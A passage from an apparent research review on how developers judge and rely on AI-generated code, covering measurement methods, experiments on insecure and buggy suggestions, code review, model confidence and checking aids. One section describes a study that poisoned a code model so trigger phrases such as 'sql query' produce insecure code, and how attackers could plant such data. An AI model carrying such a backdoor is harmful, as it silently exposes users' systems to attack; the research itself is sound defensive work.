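An error rate averaged over a year or many kinds of work can make a developer's judgement look better or worse than it is. Suppose a tool switches to a new model halfway through a study. The old model was right 50% of the time and the new one is right 90% of the time. A developer accepts 50% of the old model's suggestions and 90% of the new one's, but within each period she chooses which ones to accept at random. When the two periods are combined, the suggestions she accepted are right more often than the ones she rejected, so she appears to be able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

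| | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 |
| New model | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 |
| Both together | 106 of 140 (76%) | 34 of 60 (57%) | 0.5 |

She has noticed only that the tool improved, but the combined figures make it look as if she can also recognise good code to some extent. Her reliance rose with the tool's accuracy, which is a useful form of calibration, but it is different from being able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. A study should measure both. Combining easy and hard tasks makes the figures misleading in the same way.

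Researchers also can't assume that a developer's d′ will stay the same with a better model. If a new model stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so d′ could fall even as the software improves. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) similarly finds that models that write correct code more often aren't necessarily better at giving their wrong code lower confidence scores.

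Researchers therefore need to record the exact model behind each suggestion, the date and the type of task, and measure the error rate on the same tasks that the developers saw. A public benchmark score can't replace that error rate, because the benchmark's tasks may be much easier or harder than the developers' tasks. Recording the exact model isn't always possible, because some companies keep their model versions confidential, as in Jiang and colleagues' study.

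### A study that measures belief and behaviour together

A study that avoids most of these problems would follow the same developers and the same suggestions from first impression to final code.

| What to record | How | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| General trust | A survey question before the tasks begin | Comparing stated trust with later behaviour |
| Model, date and task type | Automatic log | Separate error rates |
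| Confidence in the suggestion | A rating from 0% to 100%, before and after checking | Calibration error and AUC |
| Decision | Accept, change or reject | Both acceptance rates, d′ and c |
| Checking | Time spent, files opened, tests run | Whether checks improve decisions |
| Edits | The suggestion and the final code | Finding errors that developers repaired |
| Correctness | Hidden tests and expert review of the suggestion and the final code | The verdict for every other measure |

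The expert reviewers shouldn't know what the developer decided. Shah and colleagues point out that acceptance is harder to count when there is no inline suggestion to accept, so for chat tools the log has to record which code the developer copies.

Suppose two developers receive the hotel function that counts one night too many. One says she is 90% sure it is correct, accepts it after ten seconds and changes nothing. The other says 50%, accepts it, runs it for a stay from 1 to 3 June, sees three nights instead of two and deletes the `+ 1`. Both count as acceptances, so a study also needs to record confidence, checks and edits to distinguish the first developer's over-reliance from the second's successful check.

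*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) proposes measuring how long developers take to decide on a suggestion after it appears, and dividing that time into reading, running tests and comparing alternatives. A short time isn't good or bad in itself, so researchers should interpret it together with the result.

To test whether developers rely less on the tool when errors carry a larger penalty, researchers could pay a bonus for each correct function and randomly vary the penalty for errors. A well-calibrated developer would check more, or accept less of the tool's code, when the penalty is high. In a random selection of tasks, researchers could also ask her what the function should return for two or three inputs before she sees the tool's code. This would show whether she understood the task, and would take much less time than having her write the function.

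Getting enough data is the main practical difficulty. In a pilot, Kaufman and Murali found that people began to lose attention after 10 items, so 30 suggestions per developer would probably need three sessions. Even then, if 9 of the 30 suggestions were wrong, one person's d′ would be uncertain by about ±1.1. A study of 100 developers could describe the group fairly precisely, but it shouldn't rank individuals.

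This is harder with a very accurate tool. If it is wrong only 3% of the time, 30 suggestions will contain about one error. Researchers could generate about 300 suggestions in advance, include all 9 or so natural errors in the test, and adjust the results to the tool's real error rate. At A's two acceptance rates, about 1.2% of the code accepted from such a tool would be wrong. But this assumes that she is as alert when errors are rare as when they make up a third of what she sees. Researchers could test that assumption by giving some developers suggestions at the natural error rate, though they would need many more suggestions to collect enough errors.

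## Does reliance follow the real error rate?

Developers seem to adjust their reliance to the errors they can see. Most notice when AI code fails a test and try to repair it, but most participants in the available experiments have accepted code that works but is insecure. Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes than with human ones, which may lead them to reject good code but could also be a fair response to more errors. Few experiments include both correct and wrong code, so researchers can seldom calculate how often developers accept each, and they need both rates to judge calibration.

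### Insecure code in the experiments of 2023

Two experiments from 2023 are dated because the tools have changed so much, but later researchers still build on them. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, and only some of the participants had an AI assistant. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. This comparison of finished programs doesn't show how often people accepted wrong code from the assistant, because they could have written the insecure lines themselves.

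In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained an open language model, CodeGen, on insecure examples so that ordinary phrases in a request, such as "sql query", made it suggest insecure code. An attacker could do the same by hiding insecure examples in the public code that models learn from.

Oh and colleagues then had thirty professional developers from three companies complete three tasks in Python. The developers encrypted users' social security numbers, looked up records in a database and found the internet address for a domain name. Ten of them used the model as a code generator, describing what they wanted in English. Ten used it for code completion, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers didn't tell the developers about the tampering.

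The table shows how many developers' programs had each flaw. The number in brackets is how many of those programs got the flaw from the tool's suggestion.

| Flaw | Generator | Completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption method | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Database open to injected commands | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
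| Operating system open to injected commands | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |
| All four | 34 of 40 (33) | 24 of 40 (13) | 16 of 38 |

With the generator, 33 of 40 outcomes contained the planted flaw. One developer ignored the tool in the last task and never saw its suggestion, so the wrong-acceptance rate was 33 of 39, or about 85%. The 13 of 40 for code completion isn't an acceptance rate, because half of that group pasted code from websites, which didn't trigger the tool. All the tool's suggestions for these decisions were insecure, so neither group has a correct-acceptance rate, and we can't tell from these figures whether developers would have accepted secure code more readily.

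Nine of the ten developers without a tool left the database open to attack, so accepting the tool's version of that code added little harm. For the other three flaws, developers with the generator did much worse than those without a tool.

All but one of the 90 programs worked, so running the code would have revealed none of these flaws. Running the code was the most common check among the researchers O'Brien and colleagues surveyed. Four developers in the generator group said they weren't confident they understood the code, but they submitted it once it did what the task required.

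Security expertise didn't reliably help. In the generator group, the planted flaw ended up in 11 of the 16 outcomes from security specialists and 22 of the 24 from other developers. In the completion group, specialists did worse, with the flaw in 9 of their 16 outcomes compared with 4 of 24 for the others. Each group had only four specialists, so chance could explain either difference.

Oh and colleagues had also surveyed 238 people, about 90% of them students, about their trust in such tools. Half (50.8%) said they often or always trusted code completion, but only 12.2% said the same of code generators. People who trusted a tool more were somewhat more likely to use it, with correlations of 0.30 for completion and 0.26 for generators. Yet the developers in the laboratory study accepted far more planted flaws from the generator than from completion, even though survey respondents trusted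 generators less. The survey and the laboratory study involved different people, so this doesn't show that anyone acted against their own opinion.

The reasons for distrust may explain the contrast better. Most people who distrusted generators complained of bugs or of code that didn't meet their needs, and only three respondents mentioned security. Distrust of that kind leads a developer to check whether the code runs. Many respondents would also have struggled to find security flaws if they had looked. When shown two insecure pieces of code and asked which lines were vulnerable, 41.2% found the first flaw, 18.5% the second and 8.4% both.

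One developer in the laboratory rejected the generator's code for two tasks because he wasn't sure the tool was reliable. He under-relied on it if we judge only whether the code worked, but he was right to reject the code on security grounds. However, his own encryption code also had a hard-coded key.

### Professionals with a newer assistant

Later studies have found similar lapses. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Serafini and colleagues gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers, and many of them trusted insecure suggestions such as MD5, an obsolete method of scrambling data.

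Bappy and colleagues studied flaws that occurred naturally in the AI's answers rather than planting any. They recruited 15 professional developers between November 2025 and January 2026, interviewed them about security, and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Most participants chose one of three tasks: adding a way for users to update their profiles, setting up a new project, or repairing an upload function that sometimes mixed up different users' files. The instructions didn't mention security.

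Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One saw that the agent's code took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and its answer covered attacks that flood a server with traffic, which he hadn't considered. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

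Before the tasks, most participants had rated their trust in AI output between 4 and 7 out of 10, and a majority had said they didn't fully trust it with security-sensitive work. Here the same professionals stated their doubts and then relied on the code. Few of them, if any, asked for secure code in their first prompt. (The paper gives the number as none in one passage and implies two in another.)

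The interview had just reminded participants of security, which should have made them more alert than usual, but they had nothing at stake in the exercise. One said he was satisfied with the result but "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". The share who caught a problem, 14%, is close to the share of testers who rejected the planted command in Anthropic's experiment, but with only 14 people the true figure could be from about 2% to 43%. It is also a share of developers, so it can't be used as a wrong-acceptance rate. Calculating that rate would require a count of the flaws in each session, and the flaws differed with the task each participant chose.

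Some participants varied their reliance by task. One said he would use AI to set up a project "without any thought" but wouldn't trust it to debug. Setting up a project includes decisions about passwords and default settings that are hard to change later, so he trusted AI most with a task where a security mistake could last. His approach may still be sensible if the only concern is whether the code works. Experience didn't predict who would notice a problem, and the two participants who did came from different experience groups.

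### Bugs that make the code fail

People do much better when they are told that the code is wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a small program in English, and the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote it. The system then ran hidden tests on the code. If the code failed, students received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the system usually inserted a small bug that made it fail.

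One common planted bug made a function return `i + 1` instead of `i`, much like the extra night in the hotel function. The instructors had warned students that the model would probably make mistakes, and students could see which test had failed. The data cover 2,636 sessions and 6,071 responses to buggy code. The table shows what students did when the first code they received had a bug.

| | Natural bug | Planted bug |
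|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45.4% | 67.6% |
| Wrote a new prompt first | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Did neither | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Solved the problem with that response | 51.2% | 89.9% |
| Median edit distance, if they edited | 24 | 4 |

These figures don't give a wrong-acceptance rate, because the few students who did neither had seen the code fail and had probably given up rather than accepted it. The figures don't give a correct-acceptance rate either. Students received correct code in about 7% of exchanges, when the system failed to plant a bug, but they would have known from the tests that it was correct.

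The results suggest that experiments with planted bugs can overstate how well people repair AI code. The planted bugs were small faults in nearly finished solutions, whereas many natural bugs arose because the prompt had described the wrong program. Pădurean and colleagues caution against attributing the gap entirely to difficulty. The system planted bugs only after the model had produced a correct answer, so students with clear prompts and easier tasks saw more of them.

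*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors the easiest to fix. They found misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases harder to diagnose.

In the classroom data, the tool's error rate also varied widely between tasks. On students' first attempts, GPT-4o-mini's code failed the tests 34% of the time when the task was counting the negative numbers in a list, and 96% of the time when it was adding binary numbers. A student who judged the tool by the first task would have expected far too much of it on the second. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and the students were beginners, so neither percentage applies to professionals with current tools.

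Without a failing test, people may miss functional errors too. Kaufman and Murali concluded that programmers judged the assertions in their experiment poorly and with too much confidence.

### Known errors in code review

Code review should be a second chance to catch mistakes. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers catch them. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected one proposed revision, which was either correct or incorrect. The researchers also varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labelled as written by a person or an AI.

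Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. They may have found the errors harder to see, or they may have become more willing to accept a revision when they were unsure. Either way, complexity is a reason for more caution, since complex code usually has more places where a mistake can go unnoticed.

The label had no statistically supported effect. Reviewers who thought an AI had written the revision were not clearly more suspicious of it or more deferential to it than those who thought a person had. A small effect could still exist. The experiment also tested only single revisions, which a reviewer can accept with one click, so reviewers might treat a whole pull request from an agent differently.

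Two earlier experiments with students on the effect of labelling code as machine-written had mixed results. Rahman, Alam and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often if the label named a machine as the author. The changes came from an automated repair program that predates today's language models. In a 2024 study of 28 students by Tang, Chen, Ning and colleagues, participants who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), their mental workload also rose, and people couldn't reliably recognise machine-written code without being told.

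The label may therefore matter more when people have to repair code than when they only accept or reject it. None of these experiments used a label that indicated whether a particular piece of code was correct, so a reviewer who becomes stricter with everything marked "AI" will catch more errors but also reject more good code.

Features that don't affect whether code is correct, such as comments, can also change how far developers rely on it. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI solutions to a programming problem, with or without explanatory comments. They measured adoption by how closely each programmer's final code resembled the AI's. The comments affected how much code people adopted, whatever their expertise. Comments may help a reader judge the code, so the result isn't proof of poor judgement.

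### Do reviewers reject good AI code?

Researchers have reported over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Määttä and colleagues cite eight earlier works on over-reliance alone. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a literature review, also mentions under-reliance. It cites a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues in which developers rejected correct code because it was complex or poorly explained. The imbalance may partly reflect what researchers look for, since a flaw planted in code can reveal only over-reliance.

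Surveys of reviewers suggest that under-reliance could be common. Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Most respondents (78.2%) had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
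| Approves mainly after reasoning through critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pauses the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more than twice as likely to block an AI-written change that they couldn't fully verify. This isn't necessarily under-reliance. Suppose that merging a faulty change does ten times as much harm as delaying a good one. A reviewer should then block any change with more than a 9% chance of being faulty. If she puts the chance at 5% for a colleague's change and 15% for an agent's, she is right to merge the first and block the second. Respondents were calibrated only if their own estimates were accurate, which the survey didn't test.

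The answers are also self-reported. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite repository studies in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review. The large gap in stated trust also contrasts with Singh and colleagues' experiment, where an AI label made no clear difference to what people accepted. The studies had different participants and tasks, but reviewers may well be less strict than they say.

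*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) comes closer to testing under-reliance because it specifies that the code has passed its automated checks. Reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept such a change without further explanation. For all eight types of change in the survey, they were less willing if an AI had written it. The gap was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does: 146 respondents rated the AI's change lower than the human's, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39.

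Passing the checks doesn't make two changes equally good, so reviewers may need the explanations they ask for. Asking for an explanation also isn't the same as rejecting the code. The gap probably overstates the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked about additional explanation from a human.

A blind test can separate prejudice against AI from a real difference in quality. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. All but 31 of the AI-written changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years earlier.

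The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. If all of those changes were good enough to merge, their correct-acceptance rate for human code was 68%. Reviewers therefore turn down a good deal of acceptable work whoever wrote it. If a study found that they rejected a third of correct AI code, that wouldn't be evidence of distrust of AI without a similar comparison with human code. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned details.

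They accepted between a third and a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Prejudice can't easily explain the difference, because nobody told them which changes came from an AI, although they may have recognised some of the human ones. Reviewers who say they trust AI code less may therefore be responding to a real difference, at least for the models in this test, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

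However, the AI was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had one attempt at each problem, while most human developers revise their work after feedback. The result also doesn't show how often maintainers accept correct AI code, because their decisions were the standard and there was no separate review of which rejected changes were good.

### How often is AI code wrong in real projects?

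The error rate of AI code depends on what counts as wrong. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, after adjusting for how strict they were with human code. Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so the share of passing changes that were faulty must be lower than half. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better.

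Security figures vary just as widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two studies. In Wessling's, 45% of the code samples that AI models generated for testing failed security tests. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files on GitHub that were attributed to AI and that people had put into projects, and found a detectable weakness in 12.1%. Automated scanners also miss some flaws and raise false alarms, as with the warnings about agent-written code in the SWE-chat data.

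Wessling found that code from newer and larger models was no more secure than code from others. If that still holds, developers who rely on a tool more as its code works more often are responding sensibly to the drop in functional errors, but they will also accept more insecure code, because its security hasn't improved at the same rate.

The largest study of real projects, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google, 2026), compares the quality of AI and human code in C++, a programming language common in large systems. It doesn't give absolute error rates. The study uses 3.52 million code changes made at a large technology company between April 2025 and April 2026. The company's software records who or what produced each character as developers work, so the researchers didn't have to guess which code was AI-written.

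| Measure | AI code relative to human code |
|---|---|
| Failed builds (the program can't be assembled) | about 1.3 times |
| Warnings about correctness and safety | 0.94 times |
| Reviewers' comments | 1.39 times |
| Objections that block the change | 1.92 times |
| Reverted after being added | about 0.9 times |

AI code failed more often before review and drew more objections from reviewers, but developers reverted it slightly less often afterwards. Tran and colleagues conclude that automated checks and reviewers catch most of the serious errors. If so, reviewers are right to be stricter with AI code, because this stops faults that would otherwise have led to reverts.

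But the same figures could also mean that reviewers were too strict and blocked good AI code along with the bad. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how many of the blocking objections were correct. The figures for comments and objections also aren't adjusted for the size of the changes. The median AI change had 89 lines and the median human change 33, so reviewers had about 2.7 times as much to read in an AI change and may have raised more objections for that reason alone. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the outcome, although the paper reports several weaknesses in AI code.

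AI's share of new code in the major languages at this company rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026, while AI-written C++ remained less likely to be reverted than human code for most of the year. This is consistent with developers relying on AI more without letting through more of the errors that cause reverts. The models also improved during the year, which may be why the company relied on them more.

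A revert usually follows a problem that somebody notices quickly, but AI code also had faults that didn't stop it from working. It had 39% more warnings about needless copying and memory use, and it often repeated work that a shared library could have done more efficiently. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more.

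## What helps developers tell good suggestions from bad ones?

Developers catch more faults when a tool shows them a failed test or the values the code produces when it runs. Highlights can also help if they mark the right places, but a model's own confidence is a poor way to choose them. There is less evidence that explanations, usage dashboards and general warnings help, and some may only make developers more or less willing to accept all suggestions, good or bad.

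Developer B from the earlier example accepts 70% of correct suggestions and 70% of wrong ones. A notice that AI code may contain errors makes her reject more of both. A warning on individual suggestions instead marks 42 of the 60 wrong ones and 28 of the 140 correct ones, and she rejects all the marked ones.

| | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Wrong share of accepted code |
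|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 98 of 140 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 30% |
| General notice | 70 of 140 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30% |
| Specific warning | 112 of 140 (80%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 14% |

The general notice could still be useful if B was accepting too much for the stakes, but it doesn't help her choose.

### Highlighting uncertain code

A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a symbol, and gives each possible next token a probability. A tool can highlight the tokens that had a low probability, but a low probability often means only that there were several good options. For example, a variable in the hotel function could be named `nights`, `stay` or `num_nights`, so each has a low probability although none is wrong.

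*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python problems, each with a faulty solution from Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each programmer solved one problem without highlighting and one with each kind of highlighting. To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked other programmers to fix the same solutions and marked any token that at least four out of six had changed.

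One solution wrongly added a "0" to every answer. The likely-edit highlights marked only that "0", while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "if" and "return".

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | n/a | 73.9% | 35.3% |
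| The same tokens left unchanged without highlights | n/a | 76.8% | 53.5% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the probability ones, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The last two rows show that programmers edited the marked tokens much more often only when the marks pointed to plausible faults.

This was close to a best case, because the highlights came from people who had already fixed the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has seen before. The experiment also used only faulty solutions, so it can't show whether highlights would lead people to change correct code.

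Highlights may also make unmarked code look safe. Deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine programmers with likely-edit highlights missed this, as did two of the eleven without highlights. Those with highlights submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those without. The groups were too small to show that the highlights made programmers submit sooner.

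### How good is a model's own confidence?

Showing developers a probability that a suggestion is correct helps only if it matches how often the code is correct. In early measurements on models such as GPT-3.5 and Codex, Spiess and colleagues found that line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time. The calibration error across their tasks ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, where 0 is perfect.

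A developer who believed such a number would lose time. In the earlier example, where correct code saves 10 minutes and an error wastes an hour, she should accept any suggestion that is at least 86% likely to be correct. If she accepted 100 suggestions marked 90%, she would save 300 minutes overall if 90 were correct, but lose 2,360 minutes if only 52 were.

A toolmaker can use past results to rescale the probabilities a tool shows, so that it displays about 52% instead of 90%. This stops the developer from being misled about the average, but it doesn't change how the suggestions rank. If the original probabilities contained little information, rescaling gives nearly every suggestion the same score, and the developer becomes more cautious about all of them.

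In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tested whether various confidence scores could predict which lines of GPT-4o's code needed changing. They had stronger models repair its faulty programs with as few changes as possible, then compared the scores with the lines changed. Measured by Brier score, raw token probabilities did 34% worse than giving every line the same probability. After rescaling, they did only 3% better.

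A small separate model trained to predict which lines would need repair did 19% better than the baseline after rescaling. But when Gros and Devanbu trained it on other kinds of problem and tested it on functions from real GitHub projects, it did at most 8% better. Highlights based on such a model might therefore work well on exercises like those in its training data but much less well in a developer's own project.

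With coding agents, developers need to know whether the finished change works. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult tasks from real software projects. A fresh copy of the same model then read each patch (a set of code changes) and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another version, the researchers told the reviewing model to look for bugs first.

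| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that were correct | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC, bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Fall in estimate after bug hunt, correct patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in estimate after bug hunt, wrong patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

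All three were far too confident, and their estimates hardly separated good patches from bad ones (an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing). For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug hunt lowered confidence in correct and wrong patches almost equally, so rescaling the estimates could do the same job better. For the other two, confidence fell more on the wrong patches, as a useful warning requires, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

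Asking several models doesn't reliably separate good suggestions from bad ones. In 87% of cases, three models estimating their chances before starting a task all agreed on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models date from late 2025, and those reviewing code could read it but not run it, so a newer agent that tests its own work may judge it better.

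Models' confidence about security has a similar weakness. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* measures how often three older models were at least 80% confident that their code was secure when it wasn't. This happened in 9% to 17% of outputs for short, self-contained programs and in 70% to 83% for patches to real projects. Project size alone can't explain the increase, because the study counts any code that fails its ordinary tests as insecure, and the patches had a different task, repairing known vulnerabilities.

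### Showing what the code does

A tool can also help a developer check the code without itself estimating whether the code is right. In live programming, the editor shows the values that each line produces and updates them as the code changes. With the hotel function, a developer who entered a stay from 1 to 3 June would see a 3 beside the last line, but she would still have to know that the answer should be 2.

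*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 17 people, 15 of them students. Eight had the live display, and nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see. Each person received five AI suggestions for each of two problems. None of the five was correct for the first problem, and two were correct for the second.

On the first problem, three people without the live display submitted wrong code without noticing. On the second, three without the display ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right, which the researchers counted as under-reliance. Neither happened to anyone with the live display. These results would fit an aid that improves judgement, but the difference on each problem could easily be chance (p = 0.206).

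Counting people across both problems makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Five of the nine people without the display failed in one of these ways, compared with none of the eight who had it. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, although nobody planned this comparison in advance. The count also combines two different failures, running out of time and rejecting correct code. The study used a model that was already old by 2025.

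### Tests that come with the code

A failed test is a specific warning that something is wrong, but a passed test is harder to interpret because the code may have faults the test doesn't cover. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied both results with 36 programmers who used a coding agent to write Python functions. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that the supplied checks caught, and sometimes had a fault that they missed. The programmers were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

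Participants readily noticed faults that made checks fail. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults, which passed the checks, and wrongly accepted the other 61%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the faults they missed. Advanced programmers found and fixed 57% of silent faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

The experiment shows that telling people about a test's limits isn't enough to make them look for errors it doesn't cover. Developers given tests should therefore accept fewer of the errors those tests cover, but those who treat a pass as proof that the code is correct may accept more of the errors the tests miss. The experiment had no group without checks, so it doesn't show that seeing code pass them made people careless.

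Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were a better guide to whether they had caught a silent fault than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness at 4.1 out of 5 when they caught the fault and 3.5 when they missed it, while their confidence hardly differed. Before a merge, it might therefore be more informative to ask developers how they checked the code than whether they are sure of it.

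### Explanations

An explanation can help a developer find an error or persuade her that the code is right. One participant in Ferdowsi and colleagues' study chose a suggestion partly because its opening comment described the correct way to handle ties, but the code didn't handle them that way. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on hotel reviews, explanations mainly increased the use of correct advice.

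A review by Fok and Weld, summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, concludes that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. By that standard, "this function counts the nights between two dates" helps a developer little. "For 1 to 3 June, this returns 3" is much more useful because she can compare the result with the 2 nights she expects.

Agents often explain themselves by listing the steps they took. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to improve such lists for an agent that uses a web browser. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and people found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the process. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test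 with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy, and they were more confident in the answers whose errors they missed.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a live map of the project that showed which parts a coding agent had changed. The study randomly assigned 16 developers to use a chat window with or without the map. Both groups completed every task and understood the project about equally well. Developers with the map trusted the agent less and found the work more mentally demanding. The study didn't measure how often developers accepted wrong code, so their lower trust may reflect better judgement or just more caution.

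### Dashboards and feedback

Developers might also judge a tool better if they could see their own history with it. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 17 developers in 2022. Many judged the tool from a few memorable experiences, and one said it took three good recommendations to build trust but only one bad one to lose it.

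The researchers then showed 12 other developers mock-ups of several designs. One was a dashboard showing the developer's acceptance rate for different kinds of suggestion beside the model's confidence. Others showed the model's confidence in a whole suggestion or in single tokens, or its familiarity with the current file. Most developers liked the ideas, but they worried that employers would use the statistics to evaluate them. One developer pointed out that confidence scores could lead people to accept code uncritically or to reject a valid solution.

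These were opinions about pictures of a tool, so they don't show that a dashboard improves anyone's choices. B couldn't tell from an acceptance rate of 70% that 42 of the suggestions she accepted were wrong. Another participant said that seeing how much time Copilot saved would make them depend on it more. That would lead them to accept more wrong code as well as more correct code.

Feedback on mistakes is more promising. Halfway through Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They caught 28% of silent faults before this feedback and 51% after it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone received the feedback and there was no comparison group without it. A tool in everyday use could similarly tell developers which of the suggestions they accepted later needed a bug fix, though this would leave out the correct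 code they had rejected.

### Does the extra effort pay, and does it last?

Checks and warnings can take more time than they save. Participants in the same experiment spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have been spent repairing the fault. If all five were spent on checking, the check always worked, and an error wasted an hour, checking would save time only when more than 8% of the code was wrong. If an error wasted ten hours, the threshold would be 0.8%.

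Some aids avoid this problem by making checks quicker. The likely-edit highlights seem to have saved time, while the live display made no clear difference to how long people took. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes five experiments on decisions made with AI advice, in which people engaged more with the task when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. This is a reason to make checking easier before adding another confirmation box.

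Developers may also stop noticing a warning they see often, as seems to happen with permission prompts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the silent fault. The second figure comes from only six people. Across all tasks, the catch rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Any benefit from seeing a failure therefore seems to have been brief.

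*Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments*, a review of 89 studies from 2022 to 2024, lists the lack of long-term research as a major gap. The experiments on highlights and live displays each lasted about an hour, so they can't show whether developers would still look at them after a month.

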